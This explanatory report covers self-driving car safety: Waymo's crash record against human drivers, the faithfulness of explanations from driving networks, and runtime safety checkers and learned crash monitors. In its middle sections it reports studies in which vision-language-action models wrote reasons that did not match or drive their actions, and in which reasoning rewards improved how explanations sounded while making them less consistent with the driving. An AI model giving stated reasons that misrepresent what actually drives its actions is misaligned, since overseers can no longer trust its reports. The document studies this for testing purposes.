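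Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the figures for human drivers. The results therefore apply only to surface streets.

### Why the San Francisco results differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS study found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. The two figures measure different outcomes against very different human benchmarks.

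In Phoenix, Waymo and the IIHS both give a human rate of 1.33 injury crashes per million miles before Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected human rate is about 4.6, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places across the bay where Waymo's cars did not operate. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use, so its benchmark is probably fairer, and the 35% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage.

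But the location of the driving may not explain the whole gap. The choice of benchmark matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. If the lower IIHS rate were used for San Francisco, with the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would fall from 90% to 64% in that city and from 82% to 71% across all five cities. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data that other researchers would need to examine this.

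### Deaths and fault

Three fatal crashes involved driverless Waymos through August 2026, according to Reyes. Officials have not found a Waymo at fault in any of them, but much of what we know about the crashes comes from Waymo and early police accounts.

The first death happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. According to Waymo, an SUV hit both cars from behind at high speed. The resulting six-car pileup killed one person and injured five. The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, and another vehicle then struck the rider. The third death was in Dallas on August 7, 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by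 car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he hit a Waymo.

Only the first two crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance at the rate in the IIHS study. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. RAND's minimum of 275 million miles does not apply because there have been deaths and Waymo has kept changing the software.

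Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and does not publish its own judgements of fault, which it considers a legal question. Federal crash data do not record fault either, according to NBC Bay Area. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI therefore read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24, a vehicle or bicycle hit it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and the other four had mixed or unclear causes. In one of those four, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo wrote all the descriptions, so they may leave out details that would make its cars look worse.

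Most of the possible mistakes that Understanding AI identified involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just beyond an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes involving contact with the Waymo. The contact rule treats humans and Waymos alike, since police records also leave out vehicles that were not touched. But it misses part of the danger posed by a car that often stops where other drivers do not expect it to.

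### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

US companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles, but no national rule requires them to report those vehicles' mileage. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, from Axios, notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. In the federal reports that Reyes examined, Waymo accounts for 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes between June 2025 and July 2026, mostly because it has the largest fleet. Without the other companies' mileage, nobody can tell whether they crash more or less often per mile than Waymo.

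Tesla's small taxi service in Austin reported two injury crashes in July 2025. It then reported none through mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. How much those months without an injury show depends on how far the cars drove. If human drivers in Austin have injury crashes at the rate Waymo estimates, they would have a 72% chance of driving 100,000 miles without one, but only a 0.15% chance of driving two million. Tesla also redacts the description of each crash, so outsiders cannot judge how severe it was or what caused it, and they cannot repeat the IIHS method.

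Tesla has far more experience with its supervised system, which needs a human driver ready to take over. Supervised miles measure how safely the person and the system drive together, but not how often the system would crash alone, because the driver may prevent some crashes and cause others.

Zoox, a US robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Its reports describe what happened, but some of the cars had test drivers, and there is no matching figure for driverless miles.

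Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service in China, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. It has the mileage that the smaller US operators lack, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about self-driving car crashes and malfunctions. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Failures like this are hard to assess from an average crash rate, because a fleet can have a good record for years and then have many crashes on the same day.

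| Operation | Published driverless mileage | Public crash information | Comparable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes, by city | Federal reports, mostly with descriptions | Yes, for surface streets |
| Tesla taxis | No | Federal reports with descriptions redacted | No |
| Tesla supervised driving | None, because a human supervises | Reflects the human and the system together | No |
| Zoox | No | Federal reports with descriptions | No |
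| Apollo Go | One company total | No official crash data | No |

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files US reports. If 30% of human crashes happen at intersections but only 10% of a company's do, its cars may be relatively good at intersections. But they could have more intersection crashes per mile than human drivers if they crash more than three times as often overall.

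### Has the improvement loop made Waymo safer?

Waymo has updated its software many times, and its cars have continued to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after about 171 million. Waymo (2026) again reported 82% after 220 million miles, and the figure was the same after 271 million.

These are running totals, so good early results could hide a recent decline. Subtracting an older total from a newer one gives a better test. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, or 544 fewer, which implies about 663 expected and 119 observed. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals leaves about 361 expected and 64 observed over roughly 100 million more miles. That is also an 82% reduction. (A few of those miles are older, because Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison in 2026.)

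The same subtraction for serious-injury crashes gives about 20 expected and none observed. This is remarkable if it holds, but police reports are most likely to be missing for the newest crashes.

The updates have therefore not caused any large, lasting increase in injury crashes. It is harder to show that they made the cars safer. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But those rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, and if the true rate had stayed the same, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Each year's rate also combines several software versions, so it could mask the effect of a bad update.

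Crash totals also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses added nothing to its injury figures because nobody was hit. The comparison also excludes Waymo's freeway driving, which opened to the public in November 2025. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", five months after the company began installing its fix for construction zones. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo had not fixed this known problem on freeways, despite its excellent injury record on city streets.

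The totals also do not show why Waymo does so well. Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes it avoided were collisions between vehicles at intersections, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo (2025) attributes this advantage largely to the car detecting and responding to other drivers who run red lights. But a human driver who was always sober, attentive and within the speed limit would also avoid many of these crashes. The driving network, the extra sensors, the separate check on each planned path, the remote staff and the choice of streets may all contribute. To measure what one of them adds, engineers would have to remove it and compare the results, probably in simulation because removing it on the road could be dangerous.

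Another company cannot assume that its cars will be as safe as Waymo's because it also retrains a neural network after each failure. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco. Over about a million driverless miles, Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers in the comparison. Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often than those drivers over about 750,000 miles.

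## How much do partial explanations of the network add to testing?

Waymo's crash record is a good measure of how safely its cars drive on city streets, but engineers can learn little from it about why they drive that way. Explanation methods partly show what a driving network responds to, which can help engineers find the likely cause of a fault and choose what to test next. They provide much less support for a claim that the car is safe, because an explanation can be clear and plausible and still have little to do with how the network computed the car's path.

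An explanation is faithful if it identifies what led to the decision. To test this, engineers change whatever the explanation identifies and check whether the driving changes as predicted. For example, if the explanation is that the taxi is waiting because of the van opposite, the taxi should go when they remove the van.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey many of these methods and argue that they can make cars safer as well as more trusted. Each method has its own output and its own faithfulness test:

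| Method | What engineers see | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The pixels with the most influence on the planned path | Remove the highlighted object from the images |
| Decoded intermediate output | Detected objects or their predicted paths | Delete an object from what the planner receives |
| Changed-input test | Two plans for scenes that differ in one respect | The method is itself such a test, if the edit is realistic |
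| Probe | Whether internal activity reveals a concept, such as "cyclist ahead" | Alter that activity and plan again |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which of many learned features are active | Turn a feature up or down and plan again |
| Written reasoning | A sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" | Rewrite the sentence and plan again |

### The brake light on the dashboard

A network that imitates human drivers can learn to brake in response to something that braking causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on images from the same drives. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings well. The network trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians, but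 the other learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly on the road.

An average score can miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the human brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the network makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute. Suppose also that the light lags the human's braking by one decision. A network that copies the light is then wrong only twice a minute, once when the human starts braking and once when the human stops, so it scores 99.7%. A network that watches for pedestrians could easily score lower, because it cannot predict to the tenth of a second when a human will react. But when the copying network drives by itself, no human presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

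A changed-input test exposes the fault immediately. The engineers edit images of an empty road to switch the light on, and images with a pedestrian ahead to switch it off. The network brakes every time the light is on and doesn't brake for the pedestrian. As with other metamorphic tests, somebody has to suspect the light before this test can be designed.

The brake-light car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple video games and simulated control tasks by showing the network its own previous action. In Pong, the network with this extra information matched held-out recordings better but played worse. They also cite other researchers' results from simulated driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the human's actions better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network.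 The collision counts varied widely, but the network given the path also needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy is to train a network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then find the subset that works best, either by letting the network drive or by asking an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger. But n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Engineers must also divide a camera image into separate quantities before they can hide one of them.

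*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". In one common form, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In another, a network that receives recent history learns to repeat its last action. Either could make a taxi hesitate at a left turn. The taxi company's engineers could check for the first form by changing the speed the network receives from zero to walking pace while keeping the images the same.

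### Heat maps and lists of objects

To make a heat map, software estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. A common method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank image and gradually fades in the real one. If F is the quantity to explain, such as how far forward the planned path reaches in three seconds, then pixel i gets the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ during the fade

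xᵢ is the pixel's value in the real image and bᵢ its value in the blank one. The derivative measures how much F changes if that pixel changes slightly. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between F for the real image and F for the blank one.

*TuringPAI* (2026) uses this method to compare two versions of a driving model during left turns, with maps for all seven cameras. In one view, a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left seems to influence one version more than the other. The paper rightly presents this as only a qualitative difference. Erasing that person from the images and rerunning both versions would show whether each version's planned path depended on the person.

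A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced the network, but not what the network recognised there. For the hesitating taxi, the map would probably highlight the van whether the network predicted that the van would drive straight on or was responding to its flashing indicator. For a pedestrian in an orange shirt, it would highlight the same place whether the network had learned "person" or "orange".

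The colours can also exaggerate how much the images matter, because engineers usually scale a map so that its strongest pixels look bright, even if the images as a whole have little effect. A planner that relies mainly on the car's own speed, as some did on the nuScenes recordings, could still produce a bright map of the road ahead. Adding up the scores before scaling them would reveal the problem.

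Heat maps may be useful even if they explain little. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses three planners on nuScenes to investigate whether the pattern of influence across six cameras can predict a bad plan. If so, engineers could inspect the suspicious cases first. But tests on recordings often measure planning error only as distance from the human driver's path, which is a poor measure of danger.

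Decoded intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, are easier to read, but the planner may not use them. In many end-to-end designs, one part of the network produces the list and another plans the path, both from the same internal signals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out that such extra outputs do not identify the internal features the planner uses. To test how a detected cyclist affects the planned path, engineers can delete the cyclist from the list if the list is the planner's only input. Otherwise they have to erase the cyclist from the images or from the shared signals.

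### Looking for concepts inside the network

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on the network's internal activity. If the probe can predict from that activity whether a cyclist is ahead, the network contains information about cyclists. The planner still might not use that information, just as it might not use an object on the list.

With a probe, engineers have to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead finds recurring patterns for them to interpret. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which applies the method to end-to-end driving models, gives the usual reason for using it. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. If x is the list of neuron activities, the autoencoder looks for feature patterns D and strengths z such that

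x ≈ Dz

with more features than neurons but only a few of them active at once.

Suppose two neurons represent three features. A waiting vehicle produces the activity (1, 0), a wet road produces (0, 1), and a pedestrian produces (0.7, 0.7). An observed activity of (0.7, 0.7) could then come from a pedestrian at strength 1, or from a waiting vehicle and a wet road at strength 0.7 each. The autoencoder selects the pedestrian because that takes one active feature instead of two. If a vehicle was actually waiting on a wet road, this explanation is wrong.

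Engineers therefore need to intervene here too, for example by turning off the supposed "waiting vehicle" feature in the taxi's network and checking whether the taxi goes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* examines whether a driving model's features correspond to what the cameras see and how the car moves, and whether changing those features alters the model's behaviour. A feature could pass the first check and fail the second. Even a feature that passes both may be only one of several that affect the behaviour. Switching it off can also put the network into an internal state that never occurs on the road.

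### When the car writes down its reasons

Vision-language-action models seem to offer the most direct explanation. These driving networks can write a sentence about what they will do and why, and then produce a path. Nvidia trained one, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on 700,000 video segments with written explanations that link each driving decision to its causes.

Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to improve the text and the driving. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5. For consistency, software converted the planned path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the text. It gave 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The results for a small version of the model were:

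| Rewards during the extra training | Reasoning grade | Average consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only good reasoning, the explanations improved but matched the driving less often. Someone who judged the model by how sensible its explanations sounded would have missed this. Rewarding consistency between the explanations and the driving fixed most of the mismatch, but close encounters with other road users fell only with the safety reward.

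Even a perfect match between the car's written reasons and its path would not show that the car acts on those reasons. The text and the path may both respond to the same images without either affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, describes some designs in which the path does not explicitly depend on the text. To test whether the text affects the path, researchers have to rewrite the text and check whether the path changes.

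### Rewriting the reasons

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this at Uber with three models in the CARLA simulator. One of them, ORION, seemed to have the most trustworthy explanations, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time. The researchers took an explanation that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. They then tried the same words in random order, and finally a single word, "depicts", over and over:

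| Text given to ORION | Decisions with a shorter planned path | Average change after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own explanation for braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text did affect the driving, but its meaning did not. ORION's explanations had matched its actions because both responded to the same scene.

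The text that Nvidia's newer Alpamayo 1.5 writes affects how it drives. When the researchers wrote in its text that there was a car ahead, although the road was empty, the model slowed down and after 5.9 seconds had travelled 20 metres less than usual. Yet its stated intention matched its driving as little as 13% of the time at medium range from a stopped car, so a tester who looked only at how well words and actions matched would have ranked the two models the wrong way round.

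This influence can be dangerous. The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and put a false statement that the road was clear into Alpamayo 1.5's text. It hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped when they left its text unchanged. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. CARLA's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

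In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on recordings of real drives. They changed the meaning of the reasoning text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For ORION and AutoVLA, changing the meaning moved the path on average about 3% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it about 16% as far. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path between 14% and 19% as far.

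They call the connection weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a very demanding standard. The largest change in the text's meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, and by 2.1 metres at its far end, enough to cause or avoid a collision. The two studies roughly agree that the meaning of the text matters for Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly matters for ORION.

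Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. The second figure may understate how often Alpamayo 1.5 did what it wrote. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved left.

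Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by judging 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand. They rejected 50 of the explanations, mostly because the scene did not support them, as when the text described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. They chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not show how often mismatches happen in ordinary driving.

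Erasing objects gives mixed results as well. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object that a model had given as its reason, the model's new text no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always follow the new text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The model described the driving situation correctly but planned its path from a false cue that the researchers had put in its instructions.

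In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere tried to close this gap by rewarding a model for keeping the scene, the reasoning and the path consistent at every step. On about 20,000 German scenes that the model had not trained on, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The model rewarded for consistency had an average path error about 4% higher. The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching response in five of these scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

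### Finding faults and choosing tests

The evidence supports using explanations to locate a fault, as long as engineers treat them as guesses to check. On one route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. The car failed to finish in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The text had pointed to a cause, and the experiment confirmed that the text itself was part of it. An engineer would still have to find out why the model generated text about animals that were not there.

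There is also good evidence that explanations can help engineers choose new tests. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 sound explanations, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). Chance would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 1,000 such samples. An engineer with time to examine 26 scenes would find many more unsafe paths by picking the mismatches than by picking at random. Lane changes may also deserve more attention, because explanations for them were sound in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping in lane.

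*CausalDriveBench* (2026) offers a way to organise such tests. It labels each object in a scene as either affecting the car's behaviour now or only a distraction, and has models plan again after the scene changes. For the taxi, the engineers might remove the waiting van in one version and a parked van of the same size in another. If the taxi goes in both versions, it may be responding to vans in general.

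Explanations give little support to a safety claim. Two of the nine unsafe paths in Yu and colleagues' sample matched a sound explanation, so a match does not show that a planned path is safe. The samples are also far too small to rule out rare mismatches. If the taxi company checked 300 left turns and the written reason matched the path in all of them, mismatches could still occur in up to 1% of turns, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each make 30 left turns a day could then have up to 300 mismatches daily. The company would also have to repeat the check after retraining, because the link between the network's explanations and its driving may change. Unlike a bound calculated from the weights, an explanation of one scene does not guarantee anything about the next scene.

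### Should a car have to be explainable?

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argues against legally requiring explainability. In Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), Templeton imagines that the best available tests show an explainable car having a safety incident every 100,000 miles and an unexplainable one every 150,000. Templeton thinks it would be insane for a law to allow only the explainable car, since that would cause about 333 extra incidents over 100 million miles.

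But Templeton also concedes that engineers who fix one error in the unexplainable car cannot be sure they have removed other errors very close to it. A reader named Talin commented under *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* on Templeton's site that adding an incident to the training data does not guarantee that it won't happen again. Talin also thought people might accept slightly more accidents if somebody could explain them. Templeton replied that this would mean knowingly accepting more injuries to feel better.

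The disagreement about repairs matters more, because it could reverse Templeton's comparison. Suppose each repair to the explainable car removes 20% of its remaining incidents because engineers know the cause, while each repair to the unexplainable car removes only 10%. After three repairs, the unexplainable car is still ahead, at 206,000 miles per incident against 195,000. After four, the explainable car leads by 244,000 to 229,000. If repairs work equally well on both, the explainable car never catches up. None of the studies of driving models described here measured whether explanations help each repair prevent more incidents, so neither side can settle this yet.

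Templeton's argument also depends on knowing both rates. For incidents as common as these, a company could establish the difference between them with about 12 million miles in each car, by the same formula used to compare two software versions. For deaths, which are about 1,000 times rarer, it would need about 12 billion. Without that many miles, the company has to rely on other evidence, and knowing why the car behaves as it does would be more useful.

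Others defend unexplainable cars by pointing out that human drivers cannot fully explain themselves either. A driving examiner watches a learner on a short drive and infers how they will drive elsewhere, without inspecting their brain.

That inference works because examiners know a lot about people in general. A learner has usually spent at least sixteen years learning how pedestrians, bicycles and cars behave, and will recognise a person in a coat of any colour. Many millions of earlier drivers with the same kind of brain have shown what passing the test predicts. A new driving network has no such history, and two networks with the same score can differ in ways that two human learners would not. A network's faults also appear in every car that runs it. This is a strong reason not to rely on a human driving test alone to assess a network. It does not prove that the network must be explainable,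 since a long enough record on the road could replace the missing history.

A law that required explanations would also have to require evidence that they reflected how the model made its decisions. Otherwise a company could comply with a model like ORION, which gives fluent reasons for its driving but brakes just as readily when the words in those reasons are shuffled.

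## Can a separate safety checker make up for a network nobody understands?

Engineers can guard against a driving network's mistakes without explaining the network by adding a runtime checker. This separate component tests each planned path against stated limits before the car follows it. If a path would pass too close to a cyclist, the checker rejects it and a fallback takes over, usually by braking or stopping. A good checker can stop the car from acting on many planning errors, but it helps much less when the car fails to detect something.

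### The Simplex architecture

This design is older than driverless cars. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed Simplex so that factories and armed forces could safely update control software while it was running, and described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Many operators kept outdated software because one faulty update could shut down a plant. Simplex keeps a trusted controller next to the new one and switches to the trusted one if the new one leaves the safe limits. The team demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to put bugs in its software.

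*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program, which may reorder the items but not change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is correct however bad the fast program is.

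A driving decision is harder to check than a sorted list. When a decision is hard to check, Sha proposes checking only whether the system could still recover after executing the command. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the plane within the range that the simpler one can handle.

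The taxi turning left can safely brake as a fallback at the stop line, but braking in the middle of the oncoming lane could cause a collision. If the turn takes four seconds and oncoming cars drive at 15 metres per second, the checker should reject the turn whenever an oncoming car is within 60 metres. The fallback must also be able to finish the turn, in case the network slows or stops the taxi halfway.

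Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or stop it from running correctly and on time. The 1995 report also assumes that the controllers can observe the state of whatever they control. A factory can measure a tank's temperature directly, but a car usually needs another neural network to detect a pedestrian ahead from its sensor readings.

### A following distance that engineers can prove safe

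*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed rules precise enough for a checker to enforce. The three worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They do not guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop others from hitting it.

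When one car follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake

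The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars are driving at 15 metres per second. The taxi is behind, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, and might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared before braking at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The gap must then be at least

7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 ≈ 28 metres

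If the gap becomes any smaller, the taxi has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

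The proof does not depend on how the network plans its paths, so it remains valid after retraining. This is a big advantage over counting safe miles, which has to start again with each new version.

But the proof depends on the braking rates it assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the taxi needs a gap of almost 31 metres rather than 28. If rain reduces the taxi's braking to 3 and the front car's to 6, the taxi needs 34.5 metres, so the checker must be able to detect a wet road. Engineers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then grow to 42 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such defensive driving prevents a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to help set the values.

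### When the network and the checker make the same mistake

The formula works only for vehicles the car has detected. Suppose the network and the checker both rely on the taxi's perception system, and it misses a pedestrian in a grey coat. The network plans a path through the pedestrian, and the checker approves it because the road appears empty.

How much safety a company can claim depends on whether the checker's misses are independent of the network's errors. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles. Engineers test the checker on thousands of deliberately dangerous paths, in scenes that the car perceives correctly, and it misses 1% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught error every 10 million miles. That figure is right only if the checker is no more likely to miss the network's own errors than the dangerous paths in the test.

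If some of the network's errors come from perception mistakes that the checker shares, and it misses all of those, the result is much worse:

| Share of the network's errors that come from shared perception mistakes | Miles per uncaught error |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| 1% | 5 million |
| 10% | 920,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |

With a 10% share, improving the checker's miss rate on the other errors from 1% to zero would raise the figure in the last column to only a million miles. The engineers would do better to give the checker its own sensors. A laser scanner can detect something solid ahead without classifying it as a person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. Yet heavy rain can degrade two kinds of sensor at once, and Butler and Finelli's warning about supposedly independent programs applies here too.

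### Needless braking and hidden regressions

A checker can also cause accidents. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the car behind may hit the taxi. Guan and colleagues warn that too much emergency braking creates this risk, and that overly strict limits can leave a car unable to move. If the limits are too loose, the checker adds little protection. Guan and colleagues recommend that researchers report what triggers a checker, how often it intervenes and how it affects the car's progress.

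Guan and colleagues also point out that a checker can hide a planner's weaknesses. Suppose an update to the taxi doubles the network's rate of dangerous errors, and the checker still catches 99% of them. Uncaught errors rise from one in 10 million miles to one in 5 million. Over the 24 million miles that each version drives, uncaught errors rise from about two to about five, which could easily be chance. But the checker's correct interventions rise from about 240 to 480, which is unmistakable. Engineers should therefore treat every justified intervention as a failure of the network and feed it into the improvement loop, even though the taxi drove safely.

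### How well learned monitors predict crashes

Engineers cannot write a formula for every danger, so some train a second network to recognise dangerous situations. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes such a monitor, built for Baidu's Apollo and tested in CARLA. The monitor reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. With only about 35,000 parameters, it takes about 6 milliseconds per estimate.

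The researchers compared it with three other monitors. One calculates the time to a collision from the vehicles' positions and speeds, and another uses RSS distances. The third, SelfOracle, is a learned monitor that looks for unusual camera images. The researchers tuned each monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5% of safe moments, and then in about 1%. The table shows the share of moments in the last three seconds before a crash that each monitor flagged:

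| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| RSS distances | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| New monitor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |
| New monitor, retrained on its mistakes | 54% | 22% | 78% | 56% |

The new monitor did best, but it missed many crashes. When an alarm required three warnings in a row, the version without retraining detected 83% of the junction crashes and only 33% of the highway crashes at the 1% setting. It therefore missed 17% and 67%, far more than the 1% in the taxi example. Retraining the monitor on simulated scenes chosen because its estimates for them were wrong helped with crashes it had previously missed. At the 1% setting, however, it still flagged only 14% of the dangerous moments in those crashes on the highway and 12% in those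 at the junction.

RSS is probably better than these figures suggest. The test used its distances to predict crashes, but the rule is meant to make a car brake as soon as the gap is too small. A car that follows too closely usually avoids a crash because the car in front does not brake hard. The test counts a warning then as a false alarm, even though the gap was unsafe. RSS also had to use Apollo's own estimates of where other vehicles were, which were sometimes wrong.

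Even a 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for automatic braking. If a taxi fleet averages 25 miles per hour and would crash once in a million miles, it drives 40,000 hours per crash. A monitor that raised false alarms 1% of the time would raise them for 400 of those hours. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult scenes, but the rate would still have to fall enormously.

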